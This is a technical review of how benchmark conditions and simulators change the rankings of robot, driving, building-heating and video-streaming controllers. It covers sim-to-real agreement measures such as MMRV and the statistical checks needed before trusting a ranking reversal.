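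The order of DR-easy and SFL does clearly reverse on Barkour, although they are not both leading methods. DR-easy beat SFL by 59.5% to 31.1% on random terrain but lost by 28.3% to 45.2% on held-out terrain. Both gaps are many times their standard errors. On a mix of the two sets, SFL would win if held-out terrain made up more than 63%.

Other pairs score nearly the same on one set but differ more on the other. On Go1, DR-easy and Terrain-CL scored 61.6% and 62.3% on random terrain, but 38.6% and 45.8% on held-out terrain. On Barkour, ACCEL-LP and Terrain-CL scored 59.0% and 60.1% on random terrain, but 30.1% and 42.8% on held-out terrain. Terrain-CL has the higher average on both sets in each pair, so it would lead under any weighting of the two. A tester with only the random set would still have ranked Terrain-CL first, but would have missed its large lead on held-out terrain.

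Narrow gaps probably explain much of the disagreement between the two sets. Gilewicz and colleagues measured the widest gap that each controller could cross at least half the time. For six methods, at least some Barkour controllers could cross a gap of about a centimetre, adjusted for the robot's size, and those methods succeeded on 51 to 60% of the random terrains. The other eight methods could not cross any gap in the test and succeeded on 21 to 36% of the random terrains.

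Almost every random terrain contains gaps, up to 1.5 cm wide. Only one of the seven held-out kinds of terrain has trenches, and even the narrowest, at 5 cm, are too wide for any of the Barkour controllers to cross. The ability to cross a narrow gap therefore strongly affects results on the random terrains but hardly affects them on the held-out ones. SFL's controllers could not cross gaps, but they climbed steeper slopes and higher steps than DR-easy's.

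A tester could also change which method wins by changing only the difficulty setting. On Barkour, DR-easy's lead over SFL fell from 28 points to 5 when the random terrains used half of the full range instead of a quarter. At the full range, SFL was ahead by 3.1% to 2.4%.

Averaging over only the hardest quarter of the random terrains (the CVaR score) had much less effect on which methods looked best. On every robot except Spot, the methods with the best CVaR scores were among those with the best plain averages.

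A program generated both the random and the held-out terrain sets, and neither reflects how often a robot meets stairs, slopes or gaps in a real building. The benchmark shows that rankings depend on the test terrain, but it gives no reason to trust the ranking on the held-out set more than the ranking on the random set.

### Ordinary, difficult and edited traffic scenes

Val14, a standard test set for the nuPlan driving benchmark, has 1,118 recorded scenes of fourteen types. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) lists 100 left turns, 98 right turns, 98 scenes of standing in traffic and 99 of passing a pick-up area. Ten of the fourteen types have between 85 and 100 scenes. These similar counts probably come from a quota, so Val14 contains real traffic but does not weight situations by how often they occur.

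Test14-hard contains 272 recorded scenes in which the rule-based controller PDM did worst (*Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling*, 2025).

The third test, interPlan, uses edited recordings. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) added roadworks, parked cars and crashed vehicles to nuPlan scenes. It also made pedestrians step into the road as the tested car approached, and moved some destinations so the car had to change lanes. The original version has 80 scenes, and a larger one has 335. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a newer benchmark with over 230 edited scenes, including some in which a police officer directs traffic.

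*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for many controllers on all three tests. Its 80-scene results closely match the original ones. The Val14 and Test14-hard scores below come from simulations where traffic reacts to the tested car.

| Controller | Val14 | Test14-hard | interPlan, 80 scenes | interPlan, 335 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 92.1 | 75.2 | 41.8 | 69.6 |
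| Plan-R1 (learned) | 87.7 | 77.2 | 41.0 | 56.6 |
| Flow Planner (learned) | 83.3 | 70.4 | 35.4 | 61.8 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 82.8 | 69.2 | 24.8 | 50.1 |
| PLUTO (learned) | 78.1 | 59.7 | 42.9 | 57.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 77.0 | 61.6 | 33.0 | 47.7 |

Diffusion Planner beats PLUTO by 4.7 points on Val14 and by 9.5 on Test14-hard, both recorded sets, but loses by 18.1 on the 80 edited scenes. In a weighted average of Val14 and the 80 edited scenes, PLUTO wins once the edited scenes have more than 21% of the weight, or more than 38% if the larger edited set is used instead. Difficult recordings and edited scenes therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which controller handles rare events better.

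The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. For example, PLUTO beats PDM-Closed by one point on the 80 edited scenes but loses by 12 on the 335 scenes. If scores vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is plausible when a crash scores zero, the average over 80 scenes has a standard error of 4.5 points.

PDM-Closed beats Plan-R1 on Val14 but loses to it on Test14-hard. This reversal may come from how researchers chose the hard scenes, since a set made of one controller's worst scenes lowers that controller's score more than the others'. *RAD-LAD* (2026) argues that many of these scenes are hard only for a controller that can't change lanes or find a new route. Its rule-based controller, RAD, can do both, and it beat PDM-Closed on Val14 and by 5.3 points on Test14-hard. It would be fairer to choose hard scenes by a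 measure such as traffic density, or by the failures of a controller outside the comparison.

Low scores on recordings can also come from faults in the simulation. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60%. In more than half of them, the problem was with the simulator rather than the controller. In 20 scenes, the car started off the road or too close to an obstacle, or an object suddenly appeared in front of it. In another eight, the simulated traffic drove dangerously, for example by running a red light.

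The edited scenes avoid those faults, but InterPlan scores them with a different formula, which gives credit for completing the required lane changes and gives zero to a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle. PDM-Closed had the highest score of the eight existing controllers that Hallgarten and colleagues tested, but it never reached the required lane in the 30 lane-change scenes. It averaged 62 points in those scenes by driving safely and smoothly in the wrong lane. Another rule-based controller, IDM+MOBIL, reached the right lane 52% of the time but collided in a fifth of the scenes, and averaged 54. A formula that gave more credit for reaching the required lane could put IDM+MOBIL ahead in the same simulated runs.

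Different papers can also report conflicting results for the same controller. GameFormer scores 75 on Val14 in Hallgarten and colleagues' table but less than 14 in Nie and colleagues', although its interPlan scores are similar in both. It loses to the simpler PDM-Open on interPlan in either case, but beats it on Val14 only if the score of 75 is used. It is safer to take the Val14 and interPlan scores from one study that ran the same version of each controller.

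A harsher test does not always change how methods rank. Nie and colleagues trained simulated drivers to obstruct the tested car and ran seven controllers on Test14-hard with and without the obstruction. The obstruction lowered every score by one to four points but did not change the ranking. Replacing the IDM traffic with ordinary learned traffic had a much larger effect. PLUTO ranked last of the seven with IDM traffic (59.7) and second with learned traffic (76.6).

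### Conflicting rankings of heating controllers

Liebeskind and colleagues list several simulation studies that also differ on whether reinforcement learning or MPC controls buildings better. MPC beat three learning algorithms in the simulated Brussels house (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023). In a study of homes that adjust their electricity use to the needs of the grid, a learned controller achieved 62% of MPC's cost savings (Kurte and colleagues, 2021). Stoffel and colleagues (2023) found almost no difference over a simulated year, with energy savings of 7.1% for a learned controller and 7.2 to 8.4% for three versions of MPC. In systems with several energy sources, reinforcement learning beat a linear MPC when the forecasts had realistic errors (Ceusters and colleagues, 2021).

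Forecast accuracy is a test condition, like the weather, so changing it could by itself reverse how the methods rank. But these studies also used different buildings, models and comfort goals, so their results don't show which difference changed the ranking.

Liebeskind and colleagues kept the house, the weather and the comfort ranges the same, and varied the goal. A controller with a weighted goal minimised

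energy use + w · (degrees outside the comfort range),

with both terms added up over time and w set to one of twelve values up to 2. A controller with a strict goal had to stay within the range at all times. This was not always possible, because the house could start too cold, so in practice the strict controllers used a much larger w of 100 or 1,000. The table compares the strict goal with the weighted goal at w = 2. SAC and DDPG are reinforcement learning algorithms, and one degree-hour is one degree outside the range for one hour.

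| Controller | Goal | Energy per fortnight (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | Weighted | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC | Weighted | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG | Weighted | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC | Strict | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | Strict | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | Strict | 2.76 | 12.7 |

The strict goal changed MPC's energy use by 7%, the low end of the range given earlier, and the learned controllers' by 30 to 33%. If MPC had the strict goal and SAC the weighted one, reinforcement learning would appear to save 8% of energy. With the goals swapped, MPC would appear to save 23%. The weather is identical in both comparisons, so the winner changes because of the goals, not the test conditions.

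The difference of at most 2% between algorithms with the same weighted goal does not include comfort. The learned controllers with that goal had about twice as much discomfort as MPC. SAC did better than MPC on energy, but when the table's averages go into the formula that all three controllers minimised, SAC's total is 9% higher than MPC's and DDPG's is 12% higher. Discomfort varied so much between SAC's five training runs that the 9% difference is only about two standard errors, which is not conclusive with five runs.

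In the same experiment, the weather may have reversed the ranking of MPC and SAC. The twelve values of w give each algorithm a curve of energy use against discomfort. One algorithm's curve beats a point on another's if it matches or improves on that point in both energy use and discomfort. In the two cold test fortnights, MPC's curve beat 9 of SAC's 16 points and 13 of DDPG's, while the learned controllers' curves beat almost none of MPC's. In the mildest fortnight, SAC's curve beat six of MPC's eight points.

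A test made mostly of cold weeks would therefore favour MPC. But the evidence for SAC in mild weather comes from a single fortnight, and MPC received exact forecasts of the heat from people and appliances, which the learned controllers did not get.

Changing the building can also change how the methods rank. In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024) compared three learning algorithms with fixed rules in three climates. In an office, the rules earned the highest reward in every climate, and the learning algorithm SAC came closest. In a data centre, TD3, another learning algorithm, beat both the rules and SAC in every climate.

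Some of this difference comes from the goal and the rule-based controller rather than the building. TD3 saved energy in the data centre by letting temperatures stray further outside the recommended range, so an owner worried about overheating servers might prefer the rule-based controller. In the office, the comfort range changed with the season, and the rule-based controller switched its settings on the same dates, while SAC adapted poorly. Manjavacas and colleagues also used one random seed throughout, so an unlucky training run could explain why SAC and TD3 swapped rankings.

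### Testing whether a reversal is real

A tester can attribute a reversal in the ranking of methods to the test conditions only after ruling out different goals, unequal tuning and chance. The analysis below assumes that the tester saved the result of every run, not just the averages.

1. **Use one objective.** Score every controller with the same formula and list its parts separately. If the formula contains a weight, as for comfort, compare the controllers at several values of it.
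2. **Match the tuning.** Give each method the same number of tuning trials on the same conditions, and check whether training has finished. On Go1 and Barkour, success rates were still rising when Gilewicz and colleagues stopped, so those rankings hold only for that length of training.
3. **Score each group of conditions.** Put mild, cold and severe weeks in separate columns. If one controller leads in every column, changing the weights of the columns can't reverse the ranking.
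4. **Compare condition by condition.** Count the conditions on which A does better, B does better and the two tie. A group average can hide a reversal if each controller wins half of the group.
5. **Put intervals around the differences.** To compare training methods, train each one several times and calculate the interval from the averages of those training runs.
6. **Calculate w\*,** with its own interval, and compare it with the share of extremes expected in use.

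The fourth step requires an estimate of how much two methods' success rates would differ by chance. Gilewicz and colleagues had 40 test runs per method on each terrain, eight from each of five trained controllers. With that many runs, two identical controllers that succeed half the time would differ by an average of 9 percentage points. If the average gap between two methods is no larger than this, the results on individual terrains are no evidence of a difference between them. The 9-point figure accounts for chance in the test runs but not in training. A single controller that never learned to walk would lower its method's result on every terrain, so the fifth step treats each training run as one observation.

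The Barkour reversal passes these checks. DR-easy leads SFL by 28.4 points on random terrain (95% interval 25.0 to 31.8), and SFL leads DR-easy by 16.9 points on held-out terrain (95% interval 14.3 to 19.5). Both intervals are calculated from the published standard deviations. For any combination of values within them, w\* stays between 56% and 69%.

The change of leader on Go1 is not statistically reliable, because ACCEL-LP's 1.7-point lead on random terrain has an interval from −1.2 to 4.6, which includes zero. Terrain-CL may therefore be better on both sets, and then no w\* exists. If ACCEL-LP's lead is real, w\* could be anything up to about 58%.

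A tester who has the individual results can instead use a bootstrap, which involves drawing training runs at random with replacement, recalculating w\* and repeating this a few thousand times. Each training run's scores on the two sets must stay together, because a controller that walks badly will probably do badly on both. With only five training runs per method, the interval is still rough.

Searching many pairs for reversals also produces false ones. Fourteen methods form 91 pairs, so if all the methods were equally good, about five pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level on each set. Gilewicz and colleagues did not correct for this. A tester who finds a reversal this way should confirm it with new training runs of those two methods.

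With more than two groups, there is no single w\*, but the first formula still works with groups in place of conditions. Diffusion Planner leads PLUTO by 4.7 points on Val14 and 9.5 on Test14-hard, but trails it by 18.1 on the 80 edited scenes. If Test14-hard gets 10% of the weight, PLUTO wins once the edited scenes reach 23%, compared with 21% when Test14-hard gets none. The tester can repeat this calculation for every plausible mix.

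If one controller wins under all of those mixes, the tester can choose it without knowing exactly how common the extremes are. If the winner changes within the plausible range, the size of each lead matters. In the example with A and B, if extremes make up between 5% and 20% of use, A could be anywhere from 3.25 points ahead to 2 points behind. A better estimate of how often extremes occur would then be more useful than further simulator runs.

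## Checking simulated scores against the physical system

Every ranking in the previous section came from a simulator. A paired check tests whether the physical system gives the same ranking. The tester runs several controllers in the simulator and in the real world, under conditions matched as closely as possible, and compares the two sets of scores.

Most of the checks below use robot arms, because a person can put a cup back in the same place for each of hundreds of trials. Buildings are harder to check because a tester can't reproduce the same winter weather for another trial.

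### Running a paired check

1. Choose controllers that differ in quality and in kind. Include at least two that are close in quality, because the simulator will later have to separate such pairs. Saved versions of one network from different stages of training, which *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* included in its check, differ in quality but may share the same weaknesses.
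2. Match the starting conditions. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, drew the starting positions of objects at random and used the same positions in the simulator and on the real table.
3. Use the same instructions, time limit and definition of success in both.
4. Alternate the controllers during the physical runs, so that changing daylight or a worn gripper affects all of them equally.
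5. Plan enough runs. For a controller that succeeds half the time, the standard error is 13 percentage points with 15 runs and 5 points with 100.
6. Publish both scores for every controller, as well as any summary of how well they agree.
7. After adjusting the simulator to improve the agreement, repeat the check with controllers that played no part in the adjustment.

### Three measures of agreement

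Let Sᵢ be the simulated score of controller i, Rᵢ its real score and n the number of controllers. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²],

where S̄ and R̄ are the averages. It equals 1 when the points (Sᵢ, Rᵢ) lie on a rising straight line. The line can have any upward slope, so a simulator that halves every score still gets a perfect correlation.

The Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank. If there are no ties and dᵢ is the difference between a controller's two ranks, then

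ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)].

Rank correlation treats all swaps of neighbouring controllers alike, whether their real scores differ by one point or by fifty. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) accounts for the size of the difference. For each controller, the tester finds every other controller that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and records the largest difference in real score among those pairs. MMRV is the average of these differences over all controllers, so lower is better.

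| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Simulated success rate | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Largest real gap in a misordered pair | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The simulator misorders only A and B, so MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.067. For the same scores, the Pearson correlation is 0.96 and the Spearman correlation is 0.5. A developer who chose B because it scored highest in the simulator would get a real success rate ten percentage points lower than with A.

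MMRV cannot exceed the gap between the best and worst real scores. An MMRV of 0.03 is therefore a good result if the real scores range from 0.1 to 0.9, but a poor one if they range from 0.70 to 0.75.

Ties in simulated scores also affect MMRV. In SimFoundry's task of throwing away rubbish, three controllers had real success rates of 20%, 48% and 0% and simulated rates of 0%, 4% and 0%. The published MMRV of 0.067 comes entirely from the simulated tie between the first and third controllers. The tie counts as an error only for the third, which had the lower real success rate, so the MMRV is the 0.20 difference between their real rates divided by the three controllers.

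### From a scanned laboratory to robot arms

In 2020, Kadian, Truong and colleagues made a 3D scan of a laboratory and tested nine controllers for navigating a wheeled robot to a given position, both in the real room and in its simulated copy. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18 when the simulator used the settings from a 2019 public competition.

The main cause was an error in how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the controllers had learned to use this to take shortcuts that a real robot can't. Changing the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844. A flaw like this distorts a comparison of learned controllers more than its size suggests, because training rewards any controller that exploits it.

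SIMPLER (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) applied paired checks to robot arms and introduced MMRV to robotics. It tries to reduce the differences between the simulator and the real world in how the scene looks and how the arm responds to commands.

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes one way to reduce the second difference. The company recorded a real two-armed robot while people operated it, then sent the same commands to the simulated robot. A search program adjusted two numbers that set how strongly the simulated joints pull towards their targets and how much they resist motion. It minimised the average errors in the grippers' position and angle, plus a smaller penalty for the largest errors. The company used separate recordings for the search, for choosing the result and for the final test.

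### SimFoundry and PolaRiS

SimFoundry builds a simulated copy of a tabletop from a single video. It separates the objects, generates a 3D shape for each one, uses an AI model to estimate each object's mass and friction, and lets the objects settle in a physics simulator. Ranawaka and colleagues ran up to five controllers on seven tasks, both in these copies and on the real tables. The average Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.911, and the average MMRV was 0.018.

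These averages combine two groups of tasks whose results differ greatly. In four simpler tasks, such as putting a cup in a bowl, the controllers ran without extra training. For three harder tasks, Ranawaka and colleagues first trained the controllers on 50 real demonstrations per task. The figures below come from the published success rates.

| | Four simpler tasks | Three harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
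| Controllers per task | 5 | 3 |
| Average Pearson correlation | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Average real success | 49% | 50% |
| Average simulated success | 47% | 14% |
| Average gap for a controller on a task | 9 points | 36 points |

The correlations are almost the same, but simulated scores are close to the real ones only for the simpler tasks. In stacking dishes, for example, the real success rates were 100%, 100% and 40%, while the simulated rates were 34%, 64% and 0%, and the correlation was still 0.883.

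Ranawaka and colleagues raised the average correlation on the harder tasks from 0.90 to 0.95 by starting some simulated runs partway through. When the task was to put a marker in a drawer, the simulated robot started with the drawer already open. Starting partway through shows which step causes the failures. But they compared the results with real success on the whole task, so the simulated and real scores no longer measure the same thing.

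They also tested the same controllers in PolaRiS, a simulator that Jain, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. Its average correlation was about 0.31 over six tasks; none could be calculated for the seventh because every controller scored zero. Its average MMRV was 0.23.

The comparison is fair in that the controllers were not trained on data from either simulator. But the standard PolaRiS method includes a short period of training each controller on simulated data from PolaRiS, which improves the correlation, and Ranawaka and colleagues left this step out. Their result is evidence that SimFoundry works better than PolaRiS when controllers get no such training, but it doesn't show which works better when PolaRiS is used as designed. Most controllers also scored near zero in PolaRiS on the harder tasks, so one or two successful runs could change the correlation greatly.

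### High correlations from a few controllers

A simulator that ranked three controllers at random would get the order right one time in six. The table shows how quickly the evidence improves with more controllers. The middle column assumes that the simulated and real scores are unrelated and normally distributed. The last column uses a standard approximation that doesn't work for three controllers.

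| Controllers | Chance of the right order at random | Chance of a correlation above 0.9 if unrelated | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 14% | – |
| 4 | 4% | 5% | −0.45 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 2% | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 9 | below 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.59 to 0.98 |

*DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) compared three controllers on two tasks and found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real success, with an MMRV of zero on both tasks. Simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case. Each controller had only 15 runs per task, and the researchers had added one of the three to widen the range of performance. The results are good evidence that the simulator can distinguish controllers that perform very differently, but weak evidence that it can distinguish those that perform similarly.

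One weak controller can produce a high correlation even when the simulator misranks the others. Suppose four controllers have real success rates of 80%, 78%, 76% and 20%, and simulated rates of 60%, 62%, 64% and 10%. The simulator reverses the order of the best three, yet the Pearson correlation is 0.99 and MMRV is only 0.025. The Spearman correlation is 0.2. A tester who wants to choose among the best three should recalculate the agreement without the fourth.

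Testing the same controllers on more tasks adds less evidence than it seems to. In SimFoundry, simulated and real scores agree fairly well on all seven tasks, which would rarely happen by chance. But one controller, π0.5, had the best or joint best score on every task, both in the simulator and on the real robots. If π0.5 is simply the strongest controller, all seven correlations partly reflect that one fact.

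### One controller on eight tasks

For X2Real, X Square Robot compared simulated and real scores for a single controller, which it trained only on real data and ran on eight tasks in both settings. The correlation was 0.74 for success and 0.84 for a progress score that gives credit for completing part of a task.

These figures measure whether the tasks that are hard on the real robot are also hard in the simulator. They don't measure whether the simulator ranks controllers correctly, because only one controller was tested. Even for tasks, the correlation of 0.74 is uncertain, since it rests on eight points and has a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.95.

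On the five easier tasks, the correlations were 0.96 for success and 0.99 for progress. The three tasks that needed precision lowered the overall figures. In one of them, placing a pair of glasses on a shelf, the controller succeeded 70% of the time on the real robot and never in the simulator.

Recordings of the runs explain part of the difference. When the controller moved a spoon into a bowl, the real robot picked up the spoon at the first attempt, while the simulated robot typically needed many. The simulated robot still succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 100% for the real one, because a failed attempt did no harm. A failed attempt with the glasses could fold their legs, a situation the controller had not learned to handle. The same small error in the simulation therefore lowered the success rate by 20 points for the spoon and 70 points for the glasses.

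X Square Robot then used the full benchmark of 44 tasks to compare four controllers, and one of its own models ranked first. Checking that ranking would require running all four on real robots. The four were also trained on simulated demonstrations, while the controller in the paired check was not, so the correlations may not apply to them.

### Matched and unmatched scenes

A simulator that copies one table accurately may be less accurate for a different table, a new object or different lighting. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* found with VLA-Arena that a simulator can rank controllers correctly under one kind of change but not under another.

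The table extends that comparison to other simulators. It gives averages over four kinds of change (lighting and image quality, layout, wording, and objects) for the same five controllers. SIMPLER's figures leave out unfamiliar objects.

| Simulator | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
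| REALM, after extra training | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.015 |

With five controllers, about 12% of random rankings would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more. Good agreement on several kinds of change is less likely to be luck, but each real score is still based on five runs per task.

The recommended recipe has three parts:

- Use a simulator with realistic images and physics.
- Check that the changes that do the most harm on the real robot also do the most harm in the simulator. Among the three simulators, only REALM had unfamiliar objects as the most damaging change and lighting as the least, as on the real robot.
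- Before testing, train each controller briefly on a small amount of data from the simulator.

The last step helps because a controller that has only worked with real camera images may do badly in a simulator just because the images look different. Too much of this training makes the controller memorise fixed movements and hides how well it copes with change. The training also changes the network, so if the robot later runs the original one, the simulation will have tested the wrong controller.

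SimFoundry's training experiments directly compare matched and unmatched objects. Ranawaka and colleagues trained a two-armed robot entirely in simulation to put a pot on a stove, using the original pot alone or with one, three or nine altered versions of it. They tested the four controllers with the original pot and with pots none of them had trained on. The unfamiliar pots in the simulator were not copies of the real ones.

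| Altered pots in training | Original pot, simulated | Original pot, real | Unfamiliar pots, simulated | Unfamiliar pots, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 91% | 17% | 14% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 27% | 38% |
| 3 | 93% | 94% | 35% | 16% |
| 9 | 100% | 99% | 93% | 64% |

With the original pot, the simulated and real success rates differ by at most six points, and MMRV is 0.0025. With unfamiliar pots, MMRV is 0.11 because the controller trained with three altered pots does better in simulation than the one trained with a single altered pot, but worse in reality. The real gap between them is 22 points, slightly less than two standard errors with 25 runs each, so the misordering could be due to chance. The 29-point drop from simulated to real success in the last row is harder to explain by chance.

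### Large real differences that disappear in simulation

A simulator can also give nearly equal scores to controllers that perform very differently in the real world. In 2023, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues tested three ways of making a robot find an object, such as a sofa, in a home it had never visited. The end-to-end method used one network to turn camera images directly into movements. The modular method learned where to look, but used a separate part to recognise objects and map them. The third method explored with fixed rules.

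| Method | Simulation | Six real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Fixed rules | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the simulated scores would have judged the last two methods equally good. The researchers attribute the end-to-end method's failure to the difference between simulated and real images. The modular method avoided most of this problem because its decisions depended on the map instead of the images.

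The three methods happen to rank in the same order in both columns, so the Spearman correlation is 1 and MMRV is zero. But the fixed rules led by only one point in simulation, which a repeat of the test could easily have reversed, and that lead didn't indicate a 57-point difference. To rank controllers validly, a simulator needs to separate them by more than its noise. The rank measures don't account for this noise, which is another reason to publish the scores themselves.

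SimFoundry had the same problem with a two-armed robot that learned in simulation to throw away rubbish.

| Altered objects in training | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 0% |
| 1 | 98% | 9% |
| 3 | 98% | 45% |
| 9 | 97% | 28% |

All four controllers were almost perfect in the simulator, so their simulated scores could not show which was best. The average correlation of 0.911 came from controllers that had never trained in SimFoundry. A controller trained in a simulator can learn to depend on details that are wrong, as the navigation controllers did with the sliding walls. Developers who plan to train in a simulator should therefore include controllers trained there in the paired check.

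### Repeating simulated hazards on a test track

Safety testers often need to know whether a simulated failure would also happen in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked this with a real self-driving car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system that uses neural networks to detect obstacles. In their scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on.

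The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario with random values for when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. They counted a version as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. About 2% were unsafe. The researchers then chose seven versions and repeated them on a test track with a dummy on a moving platform.

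| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Runs with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe, with settings close to unsafe ones | 3 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Safe, with settings far from unsafe ones | 2 | 5 | 5 (100%) |

Of the 15 runs that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were safe on the track. In one of the runs that were unsafe in simulation, the car hit the dummy. If the runs were independent and the simulation contained no information about safety, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

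The percentages are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 24 to 91% for the unsafe group and 68 to 99.8% for the safe one. Repeated runs of the same version are also alike, and the unsafe group has only two versions. All the tests used one car, one junction and one type of hazard.

Choosing cases from the middle of the safe and unsafe regions probably raised the agreement between simulation and the physical system, because small differences in timing are less likely to change the result there than near the boundary. The agreement would probably be lower for a random sample of simulated failures.

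The simulated distances were much less reliable than the safe or unsafe labels. In one version, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but on the first track run the distance was 1.94 metres. In another, the simulated distance was 4.78 metres, but the distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs.

Part of the difference came from the test conditions. The platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so a person started it when a countdown ended. To remove this error, Fremont and colleagues took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five times. They compared the car's paths using a measure of the worst deviation, in metres or seconds. The simulated paths still differed from the real ones by 5 to 11. Simulations of the same run also differed from each other by 1 to 4, because the driving software did not always respond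 the same way under identical settings. A tester should therefore run each simulated case several times and prefer cases with consistent results when choosing what to repeat on a track.

Track tests are also labor-intensive. About eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half day completing around 25 runs. Only 2% of the versions were unsafe, so 25 runs chosen at random, without the simulation, would have had about a 60% chance of including no unsafe versions.

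### Physical tests in buildings

A building provides far fewer independent runs than a robot arm or a test track. In the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues measured savings of 20.9% for reinforcement learning and 18.1% for MPC, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a 20-point advantage for MPC to a 25-point advantage for reinforcement learning. Each controller had only 23 usable days of data, and the trials took place in different winters, early 2023 for MPC and early 2025 for reinforcement learning.

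The reinforcement learning (RL) controller saved energy partly by keeping the house colder. The indoor temperature averaged 18.3 °C under RL, 19.1 °C under MPC and 19.9 °C under the ordinary thermostat, while the occupants' preferred settings averaged 19.5 °C. After adjusting for indoor temperature, Mulayim and colleagues estimated savings of 11.3% for MPC and 8.0% for RL. RL had the larger savings before the adjustment and MPC has the larger savings after it, but the difference is still not statistically significant.

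The occupants reported discomfort three times under reinforcement learning, while comfort under MPC stayed acceptable. Two of the reports came when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had requested for that time. A simulated comfort score that measures only the difference from the requested temperature would have missed both.

The trial could not compare simulated and real scores for the learned controller, which was trained on the house's own records and never scored in simulation. It still exposed a problem that simulations can easily leave out. Both controllers planned how much power the heat pump should use, but they could only send it a temperature setting, rounded to the nearest half degree. The manufacturer's software then set the power, which sometimes differed greatly from the plan. A simulator that lets such a controller set the power directly would overstate its performance.

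To check the simulator against a real house, a tester could alternate the controllers every few days through one winter. The first day after each switch would be left out, because the walls still hold heat from the previous controller's run. The tester would then run the same controllers in the simulator with the recorded weather, which would give a simulated and a measured energy use for each period. Replaying the weather is valid because the controllers don't affect it, but the number of periods would still limit the conclusions.

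In *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (Building Energy Research Laboratory, 2025), researchers at Columbia University trained controllers in four EnergyPlus models of one test house. The models had different insulation and air leakage, so their rates of heat loss differed by roughly 30%. All the controllers kept the temperature within 1 °C of the target, both in simulation and in the real house.

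This is encouraging for anyone who can't measure a building's insulation precisely, but the task tolerates imprecise values, because a controller that measures the room temperature can correct for unexpected heat loss by heating for longer. Every controller passed, so the test also can't show whether the simulator would rank better and worse controllers correctly.

The real house also stored more heat than any of the modeled ones, so its temperature responded to heating at a different speed. The controllers still held a steady temperature. The researchers expect model accuracy to matter more when a controller must shift heating to hours with cheap electricity, because the savings then depend on how long the house stays warm after the heating stops.

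## Video streaming: simulated results compared with a randomised trial

A streaming service can collect hundreds of thousands of test runs in a few months, while a house yields a few dozen usable days of data per winter. Puffer, the service whose data Alomar and colleagues used for CausalSim, began comparing video controllers on real viewers in 2019. Several of those controllers already had published results from simulated or emulated networks, which can be compared with their results on Puffer.

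### Choosing the quality of each chunk

Researchers at Stanford University run Puffer, which streams six US television channels for free. It cuts the video into chunks of about two seconds and encodes each chunk in ten versions, from about 200 to 5,500 kilobits per second. The controller picks one version before each download. A buffer holds up to 15 seconds of downloaded video, and the picture freezes, or stalls, if the buffer empties.

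Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, gave their planning controllers this score to maximise for each chunk:

quality − λ · |change in quality since the last chunk| − μ · (seconds stalled),

with λ = 1 and μ = 100. Quality is SSIM, a measure of how closely the compressed picture matches the original, expressed in decibels. The average on Puffer is about 16.5 dB. A stall of a tenth of a second costs 10 points, so it is worth accepting a much worse picture to avoid one. The controller knows the size and quality of every version in advance, but it has to guess how long each download will take.

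BBA, the simplest controller in the trial, makes no such guess. It raises its limit on chunk size as the buffer fills and picks the best-looking version within that limit.

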